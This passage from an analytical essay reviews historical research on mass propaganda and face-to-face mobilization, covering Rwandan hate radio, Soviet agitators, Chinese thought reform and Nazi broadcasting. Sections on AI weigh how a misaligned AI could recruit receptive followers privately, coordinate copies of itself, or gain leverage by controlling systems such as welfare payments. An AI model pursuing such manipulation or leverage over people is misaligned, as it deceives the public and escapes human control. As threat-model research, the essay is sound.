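Li spent three months interviewing Rwandans in 2000, and many remembered comparing stations, arguing about the broadcasts and doubting them. Some Hutu women who risked their lives to hide a Tutsi at home also enjoyed RTLM and took its advice to loot the houses of the dead.

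RTLM was useful to people who were already taking part. One survivor told Li that local Hutu gathered at the government office before a day of searches and patrols. During breaks they listened to RTLM, sometimes outdoors in groups of up to 100, and used what they heard to plan the next day. "It was to know what to do," the survivor said. The announcers' talk of "work" made sense to listeners because the government had long required nearly everyone to do weekly communal labor, supervised by officials and party workers.

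RTLM's messages also reached people who had not tuned in. A militia member called Hakiri spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then gathered people to tell them the news. When the Belgian announcer Georges Ruggiu spoke in French, which most farmers did not understand, mayors and other educated people explained what he had said. The anthropologist Charles Mironko interviewed about 100 perpetrators, and Danning reports that many had not listened to RTLM but had often heard its messages from others. Mironko concluded that the messages alone did not cause them to kill.

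This is the two-step flow that Katz and Lazarsfeld described, with a militiaman or a mayor as the opinion leader. Unlike American opinion leaders, however, a militiaman or a mayor in Rwanda could have neighbors killed for disagreeing. A mason told Li that some people opposed RTLM but did not have the strength to say so in public.

### Neighbors, families and officials

McDoom studied face-to-face influence in Tare, a rural community of 3,426 residents. Two research assistants recorded the location of every home, and McDoom used court records and local informants to identify the killers and the victims.

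The killing in Tare began on April 19, almost two weeks after the president's death and one day after his successor visited the commune to mobilize the Hutu population. The first attack, on a group of Tutsi nearby, failed. After a security meeting the next day, the attackers struck Tutsi who had taken refuge in a church and a monastery. Within four days they had killed most of Tare's Tutsi. About a quarter of the adult Hutu men took part.

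The two-week delay would be hard to explain if RTLM had been the trigger. But Danning points out that reception in this commune was poor, so we can learn little from events there about places that could hear the station well.

Men were more likely to take part if the people living around them did. For each extra percentage point of convicted killers among the residents within 100 meters, a man's odds of taking part rose by 4 percent, so ten extra points would raise his odds by almost half. The effect faded with distance, and for convicted killers it disappeared at 300 meters. It was much stronger inside the household, where the odds rose by 21 to 25 percent for each percentage point.

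McDoom attributes these patterns to social influence, such as pressure from friends and relatives. They could also have arisen if recruiters visited some paths and skipped others, or if neighbors and brothers shared grievances. Most of the killers were settled members of the community. Men between 25 and 44 were the most likely to take part, and many had wives and children.

In McDoom's *Antisocial capital* (2014), people who took part in the violence had larger social networks and more ties to other perpetrators than nonparticipants did. Ties to nonparticipants did not significantly protect people from being drawn in. The killers could presumably find well-connected men more easily and were less likely to leave them alone.

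The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii reached similar conclusions from interviews in prisons and two rural communities. In *Killing Neighbors*, she argues that ethnic hatred and fear do not adequately explain why people took part, and that local ties bound them to powerful people and to groups of killers. Scoop's *Rwanda*, a report on one of Fujii's talks, describes a man she called "Olivier" who considered himself part of a killing group but helped a Tutsi boy escape when he was away from it. He would hardly have done so if propaganda had filled him with hatred of all Tutsi, and the presence of the group seems to have influenced him more than his beliefs did.

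The evidence that officials influenced the killers is less consistent than the evidence that neighbors did. Many of the prisoners Straus interviewed said they took part because the authorities told them to, and Rwanda had an unusually large number of authorities. Its communes were divided into nearly 1,500 sectors and more than 9,000 smaller cells, and in some areas one person was responsible for each group of about ten households.

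But in Tare, living close to someone who had planned or led an attack did not reliably predict taking part once McDoom controlled for other factors. In LSE's *Social networks and close quarters*, McDoom writes that the violence began early even in some areas where local officials opposed it, which suggests that pressure also came from below. Straus describes places where moderates held out until hardliners pushed them aside. In such places the recruiters may have been violent young men who held no official position.

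### How far the findings agree

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than their reputations suggest. Straus never claimed that radio had no effect, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 90 percent of participation to other causes. Both find the strongest signs of influence among the most committed killers. Yanagizawa-Drott even uses Straus's interviews to explain the spillovers, which he attributes to local militants whom the station won over and who then recruited people in the surrounding villages. Straus's study reappeared five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's as *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), and still concluded that radio had emboldened hardliners and reinforced face-to-face mobilization.

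RTLM most likely told people who was now in charge and what those leaders wanted, and encouraged men already inclined to violence. Neighbors, relatives, militias and officials then probably brought in most of the others. The station still bears heavy responsibility. If the true number is even half of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, it added more than 25,000 people to the violence.

None of this research covers the months and years before the genocide, when propaganda may have slowly changed how Hutu saw their neighbors. Straus says so explicitly. Comparing villages would also miss any effect RTLM had on the whole country at once, for example by helping the extremists in Kigali defeat their rivals in the first days.

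### A voice without officials

Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that participation would have fallen by 10 percent if RTLM had gone silent while the army, the militias and the local officials carried on. An AI without a state could spread propaganda, but it would have no army, militias or officials behind it. Nobody has estimated what RTLM would have achieved without them, but it would probably have been much less. The station could promise that killers would go unpunished because the government was on their side. If an AI without a state made that promise, the first people to act on it would be arrested.

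A chatbot would also have trouble replacing the neighbors who recruited killers in Rwanda, because its user can close the app. The men in Straus's survey could not refuse their recruiters and then avoid them, since the recruiters lived nearby and knew where to find them.

An AI would have better prospects with people who need little persuading. RTLM had to address everyone in range to reach a few potential militia leaders, while an AI could look for such people and talk to each one privately. If the spillover estimates are roughly right, a few recruits like these could bring in many more. But Rwanda's militants recruited openly, with the government's encouragement, whereas an AI's followers would have to recruit while the police tried to stop them.

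## Why did communist parties rely on agitators and commissars as well as mass media?

Rwanda's recruiters went door to door for a few weeks, but communist parties kept people talking politics with their neighbors and coworkers for decades, in peacetime and war.

Lenin distinguished between agitators, who brought a few simple, emotional ideas to a mass audience, and propagandists, who taught theory to small groups of politically educated people. Mickiewicz finds in *The Modernization of Party Propaganda in the USSR* that until the late 1960s nearly all overt political communication in the Soviet Union was agitation, including most of what the newspapers printed.

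Inkeles (1950) devoted a whole part of *Public Opinion in Soviet Russia* to face-to-face agitation and opinion leaders. He stressed that indoctrination depended on turning party activists into real opinion leaders among ordinary people. The Soviet party tried to appoint such leaders, whereas Lazarsfeld had found them emerging on their own among Ohio voters.

### Reaching people the media missed

Communist parties used agitators partly because newspapers and radio missed much of the population. In the early Soviet years, many peasants could not read. Peter Kenez writes in *The Birth of the Propaganda State* that the Bolsheviks defined their propaganda as helping workers and peasants to understand their own true interests, and somebody had to bring that message to the villages. *About the Role of Political Agitator in the Period of the Development* (2019), a study of two provinces south of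 Moscow between 1917 and 1920, lists several other functions of agitators that had less to do with ideology than with the urgent practical tasks of building a new administration.

The media were still patchy twenty years later. *Ideology and Political Mobilization* (Brody, 1994) describes how the Soviet government ordered the confiscation of all private radios on the fourth day of the German invasion in 1941, largely to stop people from hearing German broadcasts. In many rural areas, overzealous officials also took the public sets meant for group listening. Newspapers were scarce and arrived late. One rural district received 41 copies of *Pravda*, the party's main newspaper, and only one reached a village.

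Party leaders counted on agitators to provide basic news of the war, but the agitators often failed to do so. Many had left for the front. Officials sent others to supervise farms, clean streets or check ration cards. In the summer of 1942, two towns on the Volga had no agitators at work.

Agitators are hardly needed for this purpose when people can reach an AI by phone. But the party kept its agitators long after most homes had a radio or television, so it must have valued them for other reasons too.

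### An agitator's week

At a meeting of propaganda officials in January 1941, the party secretary of a Moscow steelworks said the rules required every party member to do some agitation every day. In a factory, this meant reading the newspaper aloud to coworkers, explaining the news, answering questions and urging everyone to meet the production plan. Agitators also had to work to improve living and working conditions.

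Agitators did this work on top of their ordinary jobs. Remington (1983), in *Soviet Public Opinion and the Effectiveness of Party Ideological Work*, estimates that only 26,000 or 27,000 full-time officials worked in the ideological field nationwide, while millions of unpaid activists gave the talks. Mickiewicz counts 1.1 million propagandists in 1968–69, who taught about 15 million students. When a five-day week and a shorter midday break left less free time at work, agitators moved their talks to apartment houses and city blocks.

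The party instructed agitators at meetings, in local study rooms and through journals that printed sample talks. *Neuer Weg* (1950), an East German party journal, passed on advice from a Soviet handbook that agitators in residential areas should learn each person's worries, interests and needs. Many agitators kept folders of newspaper clippings and notebooks of striking facts. They were expected to start from something local and connect it to national policy.

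In the handbook's example, a Moscow apartment building had just been connected to gas. The agitator reminded the residents that Stalin had started the pipeline during the war, described what the five-year plan would do for Moscow, and presented the gas in their kitchens as proof that the party cared above all about working people. According to the handbook, residents should also see the agitator as someone close to them, who knew their lives and could help with their problems. A radio announcer could have told residents about the pipeline but could not have helped them get a leak repaired.

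### Reading aloud and going off script

Many agitators did the job badly or not at all. An engineer at another Moscow factory told the 1941 meeting that half the agitators in one of its shops ignored their assignments. Others just read aloud. During the war an agitator at a meat-processing plant could not remember what she had read to her coworkers five minutes earlier.

Brody thinks the agitators' caution is unsurprising, because the party regularly censured or expelled agitators who made political mistakes. Those who did speak in their own words often changed the message. They told people that winter or the size of the country would beat the Germans, when the official explanation was the superiority of the Soviet system. Moscow officials complained of lecturers who used Bible quotations learned from their grandmothers. In some villages, party organizers joined peasants in reading fortune-telling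 cards to learn the fate of relatives at the front.

The party wanted agitators to adapt to their listeners but also to keep to the party line, and it was easier to punish a wrong word than a dull talk. Some of the trouble had other causes. David Brandenberger's *Propaganda State in Crisis* (2011) shows that Soviet propaganda became livelier in the mid-1930s by celebrating heroes such as army commanders and industrial leaders. Stalin's police then arrested many of those heroes, and officials had to withdraw the books that praised them. The party's 1938 history textbook, the *Short Course*, was drier and more abstract, and Brandenberger finds that many people struggled to understand it. Brody describes a study-circle leader in 1943 who simply read from it, incomprehensibly, for 35 minutes.

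Later surveys suggest that people still did not absorb much of the message. In one, sociologists tested workers in Moscow and Tomsk after a year of political education. Seventy percent could pick out the right answers to questions about doctrine, but only 27 percent could supply them on their own. The researcher Tamara Dridze tested 300 people in Taganrog and concluded that only 12 percent fully understood ordinary newspaper articles. Remington finds her figures hard to believe, and warns that Soviet surveys often had unclear samples and left out politically awkward answers. Even so, he thinks a third or more of the population could not absorb official information without help.

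This made conversation valuable, even to people who found the official version tedious. At two Moscow research institutes, 45 percent of the scientists surveyed complained that political information sessions told them little that was new. Yet 44 percent said the answers to their own questions at those sessions were a main source of information.

People also trusted those they knew. Among workers on the Baikal–Amur Railroad in Siberia, 51 percent had learned what life there was like from relatives, friends and acquaintances, and fewer than 9 percent from the mass media. But the party could not make workers respect the opinion leaders it appointed. Remington also cites a Polish case in which a newspaper praised a model worker at each of two factories. At one factory, nearly everyone thought the paper had chosen well, and 82 percent of the workforce treated the person better afterward. At the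 other, 40 percent thought someone else deserved the praise, and 56 percent treated the praised worker worse.

### Reporting what people said

Agitators and other party workers also told the party what people were saying. A regime that had abolished independent newspapers and free elections had few other ways to find out. Party officials and the police compiled summaries of the public mood, called *svodki*. Historians have since used these to study popular opinion, as in *Svodki and popular opinion in Stalinist Leningrad* (Rimmel, 1999).

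An East German official explained how to combine listening with persuasion in a lecture to party workers, summarized in the CIA's *Organization of Mass Agitation in Shop Groups* (1949). He considered it useless to send a known party official around a factory to ask people what they thought. His plan was roughly this:

1. The party would place informants in every section of the factory and hide their identities even from other party members.
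2. They would listen to discussions among the workers, especially to what opponents said, and the party's agitation official would get a daily report.
3. Small teams of trained agitators would then start discussions in the factory, designed to acquaint indifferent workers with the party line.

The lecture shows what the party wanted, but we cannot tell how well the system worked. It could make agitation more effective, because agitators would know workers' objections before they spoke. It could also make workers more guarded, once they suspected that a friendly argument at lunch might end up in a report.

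### Commissars and comrades

Communist armies had agitators too, and the Red Army also had political commissars. It introduced them in 1918 because it had to employ thousands of officers who had served the tsar. Commissars countersigned commanders' orders and watched for treason. They also held political classes, recruited soldiers to the party and reported on morale. Stalin restored their share in command after the German invasion of 1941, then took it away in October 1942 so that commanders could make decisions alone. The political officers stayed on as deputies, so the army evidently still wanted their work on morale and indoctrination when it no longer needed them to approve orders.

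The East German army looked for agitators within the ranks. A manual in the German Propaganda Archive says they should be loyal and knowledgeable, but also "good comrades" with a good reputation in the unit. This makes sense if soldiers care more about the opinion of the men in their unit than about a lecture from headquarters.

Hitler's army kept fighting long after it had any real chance of winning, and historians have argued over how much comradeship and ideology each contributed. In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded that the soldiers' political convictions had sustained the army "only to a very slight extent". They thought the small group of men around each soldier mattered more, since it gave him companionship, esteem and a sense of security. But they acknowledged that there was a hard core of committed Nazis, and that a widespread belief in Hitler's good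 intentions lasted until late in the war.

The historian Omer Bartov replied that on the Eastern Front these groups did not survive long enough to explain why the men fought on. *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World* (Fritz, 1996) quotes letters that show how fast they could disappear. One soldier reported in July 1941 that his division was below half strength and had lost 80 percent of its officers. That autumn, a corporal in another division wrote that his company had suffered 75 percent casualties. Bartov argued that the survivors were held together by the ideology they had absorbed at school, in the Hitler Youth and in the army.

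Heavy casualties seriously weaken Shils and Janowitz's argument, but they do not prove that ideology kept soldiers fighting instead. Survivors and replacements may have formed new bonds within days. Fear also kept men in line, as Bartov himself emphasized, and German military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed. Fritz's best evidence for belief is that many soldiers praised Hitler or National Socialism in private letters without being forced to. However, many of the letters he quotes come from a published collection by students who died in the war, and students were hardly typical soldiers.

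Other answers fall between these two positions. The sociologist Elliot Chodoff suggested that ideology motivated men before combat and loyalty to the group took over once the shooting began. *Organizational Weapons* proposes that training, ritual and shared hardship led soldiers to identify with the army as a whole, which could explain why a man kept fighting among strangers.

Comradeship is probably a better explanation of why soldiers did not run away than of what they were willing to do. A close-knit platoon can surrender or mutiny together, and the mutinies of 1917 and 1918 spread among men who had served side by side for years. Loyalty to friends does not by itself give anyone a reason to burn down a village, so Bartov's argument is stronger for the army's treatment of Soviet civilians and prisoners.

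### Work teams and thought reform in China

The Chinese Communists went further than the Soviet party in using the group itself to put pressure on its members. Elizabeth Perry's *Making Communism Work* (2019) traces one of their main tools, the work team, to Soviet practice. A work team was a group of cadres sent from outside to carry out a campaign and then leave. During the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, a typical campaign went like this:

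1. The team moved into a village, lived with poor families and worked alongside them.
2. Its members asked about rents, debts, hunger and beatings, and looked for people with strong grievances who might be willing to talk.
3. These people told their stories in small meetings, which the party called "speaking bitterness". The team encouraged them to blame the landlords as a class for what they had thought of as bad luck.
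4. The team then called the village together to accuse a landlord in person. The crowd might weep, shout or beat the landlord, sometimes to death.
5. Each family received a class label, and the poor received a share of the landlords' land and goods.

In *Moving the Masses* (2002), Perry argues that this deliberate work on people's emotions helped the Communists defeat their Nationalist rivals. The meetings also gave farmers practical reasons to support the party. A farmer who spoke up might get land, and one who had publicly denounced a landlord had good cause to fear the landlord's return, so the accusation tied him to the party whether or not he believed what the team had taught him about class.

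After 1949 the Chinese Communist Party put officials, students, many workers and prisoners into permanent small groups, usually of about eight to fifteen people. Members studied documents together and criticized themselves and one another. Martin Whyte interviewed people who had left for Hong Kong and concluded in *Small Groups and Political Rituals in China* (1974) that the groups were better at making people comply than at changing their attitudes. The groups worked less well in villages, where meetings were irregular and neighbors had other ties to protect.

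The most intense form of in-person persuasion was Chinese thought reform, which foreigners called brainwashing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it. In the prisons, interrogators and cellmates attacked a new prisoner's sense of who he was, insisted that he was guilty and kept him exhausted, often in chains, until he was close to collapse. Then they suddenly treated him better and made clear that this would continue if he confessed. After confessing, he spent months in a study group learning to reinterpret his whole life as a series of crimes against the Chinese people. Chinese intellectuals went through a milder process at special colleges, where they received a friendly welcome, then had to criticize one another and finally wrote a long confession.

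The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied American prisoners, described the process in three stages. "Unfreezing" destroyed the social support for a person's old beliefs, "changing" provided new beliefs, and during "refreezing" other people confirmed them. His account suggests why the results might not last, since released prisoners went home to people who rejected the new beliefs and supported the old ones.

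Few of the Westerners Lifton interviewed after they had been through thought reform in China were real converts. When he contacted many of them again three or four years later, most were more critical of Chinese communism, though some still felt guilt or confusion. Of several thousand American soldiers captured in the Korean War, 21 refused to go home after the armistice, and most of those eventually left China. Lifton's interviews exclude anyone who was persuaded and stayed in China, so they probably understate the lasting effects. But when Mao invited criticism of the party in 1957, many intellectuals who had been through thought reform criticized the party so sharply that he soon had large numbers of them punished. Even inside China, people subjected to several years of group pressure had often learned what to say but kept their own opinions.

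### Agitators and chatbots compared

The table sets what a human agitator could do beside what a chatbot can do.

| Feature | Human agitator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Could answer questions, but often read aloud to avoid mistakes | Can answer questions at any hour, for as long as the user wants |
| Adaptation to the listener | Knew a small group from daily life | Can use whatever each of millions of users has told it |
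| Local standing | Depended on a reputation among coworkers or neighbors | Has no reputation as a coworker or neighbor |
| Physical presence | Could attend meetings, share work and notice who was absent | Needs people or machines to act for it |
| Surveillance | Could report both talk and conduct | Can record every word a user types, but sees little else |
| Reward and punishment | Could get someone help, or get them into trouble | Has only the powers that people or connected systems give it |
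| Cost per contact | Time taken from a worker's job or rest | Often a few cents |

The chatbot's advantages are mostly in conversation. Soviet agitators were bored, busy, badly informed and afraid of saying the wrong thing. A chatbot can explain a difficult article to someone who did not understand it, then explain it again in simpler words. The scientists disliked the lectures but valued the answers, which suggests that this ability is very useful, and later experiments have measured how far such conversations change opinions. An AI pursuing its own aims would also find it easier to adapt a message while keeping to the line, because copies of the same model could share both the aim and the knowledge needed to improvise.

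Surveillance is harder to compare. People have less to fear from a chatbot than from a party official, so an AI that could keep and search its conversations might give a fuller picture of its users' grievances than East German informants gave of their coworkers'. But the informants heard what workers said to one another, and an agitator could see whether someone who had promised to come to a meeting came, whereas a chatbot has only what the user tells it.

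Chatbots differ most from human agitators in what happens after the conversation. When sociologists asked Soviet workers who had broken labor rules which penalty was most effective, 40 percent chose a discussion by their coworkers, slightly more than chose the loss of a bonus. A chatbot cannot make a user face the same disappointed coworkers every morning, move in with a poor family as a Chinese work team did, or share the danger of a battle.

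An AI can therefore explain, answer questions and find out what people think, which was half of the agitator's work. The other half depended on a known person in a particular place, backed by a group or a party. To do that half, a misaligned AI would need human followers whose neighbors and coworkers already respected them, or control over something people could not easily do without. For example, control of a system that assigns shifts or approves welfare payments could give it some of the power that an agitator got from the party.

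## Did state propaganda create new loyalties or activate old ones?

Historians have often argued that Nazi propaganda mainly activated old loyalties. Ian Kershaw wrote in a 1983 essay that it worked best where it built on values and prejudices that Germans already held, and much less well where it tried to create new ones. Welch takes the same view in *Nazi Propaganda and the Volksgemeinschaft* and quotes the novelist Aldous Huxley, who wrote in 1936 that the propagandist "canalises an already existing stream". Huxley added that in a country without water, "he digs in vain". Lazarsfeld and Merton's term "canalization" uses the same image.

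Welch identifies four main themes in Nazi propaganda: national unity, racial purity, hatred of enemies (increasingly Jews and Bolsheviks) and charismatic leadership. All four had roots in a nationalist tradition more than a century old and were already familiar to Germans in 1933. Welch examines national unity in detail, comparing how workers and young people responded to it.

### Workers and the people's community

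The Nazis promised a *Volksgemeinschaft*, or people's community, in which Germans would put the nation before their class, church or region. The idea had some basis in memory, since the German right had for years looked back fondly on the outbreak of war in August 1914, when the Kaiser declared that he recognized no parties, only Germans. But industrial workers also had their own unions and parties, so their response is a good test of whether propaganda could replace one loyalty with another.

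Nazi propaganda mostly could not create new loyalties among workers. Regular underground reports sent to the exiled Social Democrats by contacts in Germany describe workers who saw through the slogans but took the benefits. The Labor Front, which had replaced the unions, offered sports fields and swimming baths, but workers complained that they often had to build them in their spare time without pay. Its leisure organization, Strength through Joy, became very popular because of its cheap package tours. Workers also paid millions of marks into a savings scheme for the Volkswagen, though none of them ever received a car. The exiles had reason to stress discontent, so their admissions that some of these programs were popular are more believable.

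Kershaw found that in Bavaria the idea of a "people's community" did little to change behavior, which still depended on material interests. Welch thinks this is too strict a standard, because it judges the propaganda by the Nazis' claim to have overcome class. The regime could manage with workers who did not resist, and it got them. More than a third of the workforce was unemployed in 1933, but by the summer of 1939 only 74,000 people were. A man who credited Hitler with his job had not necessarily changed his values, since he had wanted a job all along. Welch suggests that the propaganda was enough to suspend older loyalties without destroying them, which fits the labor movement's quick return in 1945.

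Young people fit the activation thesis less well. By 1935, four years before membership became compulsory, 60 percent of them belonged to the Hitler Youth. One underground report from 1934 describes sons who came home enthusiastic and demanded that their parents give up Marxism and stop associating with Jews. Henry Metelmann's father hated the Nazis and could not understand why his son wanted to join the Hitler Youth. Metelmann recalled that his family was poor and that the uniform made him feel important for the first time. By the time the army called him up at 18, he believed fully in Nazi principles.

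That was conversion, though a relatively easy kind, since a young boy has few political loyalties to give up. It also depended on ordinary wishes unrelated to Nazism, such as company, status and some independence from parents. Some teenagers resisted, including two small groups. The Edelweiss Pirates, gangs in western Germany, rejected the drill and discipline of the Hitler Youth, and the more prosperous Swing Youth preferred jazz.

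### German radio changes sides

Welch's evidence consists largely of reports by informants, who could not measure how many people the propaganda had influenced. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimates this from two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast. Radio was largely apolitical until 1929. It then carried political news that favored the government until January 1933, and Nazi politicians were rarely on the air. After Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, they gave 28 radio speeches in the five weeks before the next election, including 16 by Hitler.

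Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in each of 958 districts from the location and power of the transmitters. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception, adjusting for differences such as population and earlier voting. In September 1930, each extra percentage point in a district's predicted rate of radio subscription went with a Nazi gain that was 0.217 points smaller. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76 percent, so radio cost the Nazis about

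0.217 × 18.76 = 4.1 percentage points.

Without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in an earlier election instead of 18.2. In March 1933 the effect reversed, and radio raised the Nazi vote by an estimated 2.9 points, from 41.0 to 43.9 percent. The reversal appears even with reception held at an earlier year's level, so the change in what radio broadcast explains it better than the spread of radio does.

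These effects are modest, and the figures for a Germany without radio assume that the pattern continues down to zero subscriptions. The Nazi campaign of 1933 was also aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. The effect on party membership was much larger. By the same kind of estimate, radio accounts for 58 percent of the people who joined the party in the first two months of Nazi control over broadcasting. But some of them may have learned from the radio who was now in charge and joined to protect their careers, not because broadcasts had persuaded them.

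### Where the broadcasts backfired

The most direct evidence for activation comes from the later 1930s, when antisemitic radio propaganda intensified. Adena and colleagues measured ordinary Germans' response by counting the antisemitic letters that each city's residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. They also counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, which the study treats as mostly a result of denunciations. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in radio signal strength (a typical difference between cities) raised the number of letters by 22 percent and the number of deportations by 21 percent.

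The effect of radio varied sharply between towns. During the Black Death, many German towns massacred their Jewish residents, and earlier research had found that the same towns tended to be more antisemitic six centuries later. The estimated effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average in towns where a pogrom took place in 1349. But in towns that had a Jewish community and no pogrom, the same increase in signal strength *reduced* letters by 45 percent and deportations by 28 percent. Radio also had more effect in places where voters had supported an extreme nationalist party in 1924, and in places where a few people had owned most of the land.

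A medieval massacre is a very indirect measure of what people thought in 1937. Deportations are also a doubtful measure of public feeling, because they depended on the police as well as on neighbors. The letters are better evidence because people wrote them voluntarily, and they show the same pattern as the deportations. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938, which party officials had organized.

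The broadcasts made people in tolerant towns less willing to take part in persecuting Jews, so some listeners must have reacted to the message itself. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could now persecute Jews without punishment, they might have had no effect in these towns, but they would not have reduced people's willingness to take part. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the claims were false came to think worse of the government that made them, as readers of crude propaganda did in Huang's Chinese experiment.

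### Mercier's case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a general explanation for such results in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues from evolution that if speakers could easily mislead their listeners, people would have done better to stop listening, and human communication would have broken down. Since it has not, he concludes that people must have ways of sorting useful messages from harmful ones, which he calls "open vigilance".

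Mercier argues that people first compare a message with what they already believe. When the two clash, they tend to reject the message unless it comes with arguments they find convincing or from someone they have reason to think well informed and well disposed toward them. Mass propaganda does badly on both counts because it cannot adjust its arguments to each listener's objections, and its audience seldom knows the speaker. Mercier therefore expects it to succeed mainly when it tells people what they already think or justifies what they already want to do, and he cites Nazi Germany as an example.

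Mercier's theory implies only that a bare assertion from a distant source will rarely change people's minds, not that people never change them. It also allows for a slower method, since a government that runs the schools and the news can influence the beliefs against which people will check its later messages. The German evidence on adults fits the theory well, but Metelmann's generation suggests that this slower method can work.

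### Government radio and ethnic identity in Rwanda

After the genocide, Rwanda's new government under Paul Kagame tried to weaken strong ethnic identities by telling citizens that they were Rwandans rather than Hutu or Tutsi. It rewrote schoolbooks, made public talk of ethnicity illegal and used the state station, Radio Rwanda, to spread the message. Critics argued that people were only pretending to get along because they feared the authorities.

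Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, tested this with 438 people from 52 villages in 2013 and 2014. Like Yanagizawa-Drott, they used Rwanda's hills to compare villages with and without reception in the same district. They adjusted for many differences, including the level of violence in 1994 and whether the village could receive RTLM. The government does not normally let researchers ask about ethnicity, so they inferred it from eligibility for a genocide survivors' fund open only to Tutsi.

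The first test measured how readily people sorted others by ethnicity without being asked to:

1. A researcher laid out photographs of eight men, four Hutu and four Tutsi, and read a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks.
2. After a short break, the researcher read the statements again and paid participants for each one they matched to the right man.
3. Blouin and Mukand then looked at the mistakes. A person who confuses one Hutu with another, but seldom a Hutu with a Tutsi, has probably filed the men by ethnicity.

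If people had guessed at random, about 43 percent of their mistakes would have fallen within the same ethnic group, since three of the seven wrong photographs show men of that group. The actual figure was 86 percent. It was 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages that could receive Radio Rwanda, but most mistakes there still fell within the same group.

The other tests came closer to measuring behavior. Participants picked partners for a task in which poor cooperation could cost them money. The share of partners chosen from the other group was about 16 percentage points higher among participants from villages with reception than among those from villages without it. In another task, participants received about a day's wage and decided how much of it to hand to a stranger, knowing that the researchers would double the gift and the stranger could return some of it. When the decision was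 private, people from villages with reception offered 47 percent more to strangers from the other group than people from villages without it. Their offers to members of their own group were no different.

Some participants made this decision in private, while others had their offers written on a board for everyone to read. In villages without the station, public offers were more than 25 percent higher than private ones, which looks like the preference falsification the critics suspected. In villages with it, public and private offers were about the same. The radio seems to have brought people's private conduct closer to what the government wanted them to show in public.

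The partner and a researcher still knew about the private offers. The 47 percent estimate also rests on a small sample, since only 242 people played the private version and not all of them had a partner from the other ethnic group. A generous offer to a stranger during an afternoon's experiment is also weak evidence of how people would behave in a crisis.

Still, this is hard to describe as simple activation. Many of the participants had lived through a genocide organized along ethnic lines, and the broadcasts encouraged them to care less about the division. The message did have a basis, because Hutu and Tutsi share a language and much of their culture, and officials deliberately emphasized both. Baldwin points out in *Constructing identity through commemoration* that state policy is inconsistent, because the state refuses to recognize ethnic groups for most of the year, but ethnic identity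 returns to public speeches and programs during the annual commemoration of the genocide.

### New politics textbooks in China

The second piece of counter-evidence comes from Chinese high schools. Between 2004 and 2010, nearly every province introduced new politics textbooks, which the government had commissioned to give students what it called a correct worldview. The books added material on the rule of law, "socialist democracy" and the dangers of leaving the economy to the market. Provinces adopted them in different years and only for students just starting high school, so two students from the same province who began a year apart could study completely different books.

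Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. Their basic model was

y = province effect + cohort effect + β × new curriculum

where y is a student's answer and the last term is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the others. The first two terms remove lasting differences between provinces and nationwide differences between year groups, which leaves β as the estimated effect of the books.

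Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more skeptical of unrestricted democracy and free markets, as the books intended. These attitudes shifted by about 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The change did not fade among the older students, some of whom had left high school several years earlier.

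Other parts of the program failed. The books had no clear effect on how students saw China's ethnic minorities or their own national identity. Students' views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to growth.

Students' behavior changed less than their opinions. They reported no significant difference in political activity, such as voting or joining political organizations, or in working with classmates from ethnic minorities. But they were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, which fits their doubts about markets. Cantoni and colleagues note that these students had few opportunities to take part in politics, so the survey may have missed changes that would appear later.

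Students were probably not just repeating what the textbook had taught them to say, because the questions did not resemble exam questions, the answers varied widely, and a fifth of the students rated their trust in the central government at 3 out of 5 or lower. The books also did not increase their trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, so the effect was specific to the subjects the books covered. A bigger limitation is that fewer than one in five undergraduates answered the survey, and all of them attended one of China's most selective universities. A follow-up on paper reached 347 students who had ignored the first survey and produced similar results for trust in officials and for markets, but quite different ones for political behavior and for students' faith in the judgment of ordinary people.

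The study probably understates what Chinese schooling can do, because both groups had learned politics from Communist Party textbooks. It measured the effect of replacing one official account with another, among bright students who could look up alternatives online.

### What the successes shared

The Rwandan and Chinese results show that governments could change how people saw their neighbors and rulers, as well as activate loyalties they already held. Some of those changes were not limited to what people told interviewers. But these governments had advantages that few other propagandists have.

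Time was one factor in creating new loyalties. Radio Rwanda had promoted a new national identity for about a decade, and Chinese students spent their high school years under a new curriculum. Many members of the Hitler Youth joined at age ten. German radio influenced an election in only five weeks, but voting for a different party is a much smaller change than acquiring a new loyalty.

State institutions reinforced the message in each country. Rwandans had to do communal work once a month with neighbors of every ethnicity, and the police could arrest people for "genocide ideology", a vaguely defined crime. These policies applied in villages with and without radio reception, so they cannot easily explain why the two groups of villages differed. But they may explain why the broadcasts were believable, and Blouin and Mukand's comparison cannot show what radio would have achieved without them.

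People also had practical reasons to pay attention. Rwandans whom officials suspected of ethnic prejudice could lose access to cooperatives and public services. Chinese students needed the politics course for the university entrance exam, and German workers wanted jobs and holidays. But the size of the reward may not matter much. Science students in China had far less at stake in the politics exam than humanities students, yet the new textbooks changed their views about as much.

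Finally, each government appealed to an identity that people already had to some extent. Germans already thought of themselves as German, and Rwandans already shared a language. Because these advantages occurred together, we cannot tell from the studies which of them a propagandist needs.

### A principal with no people of its own

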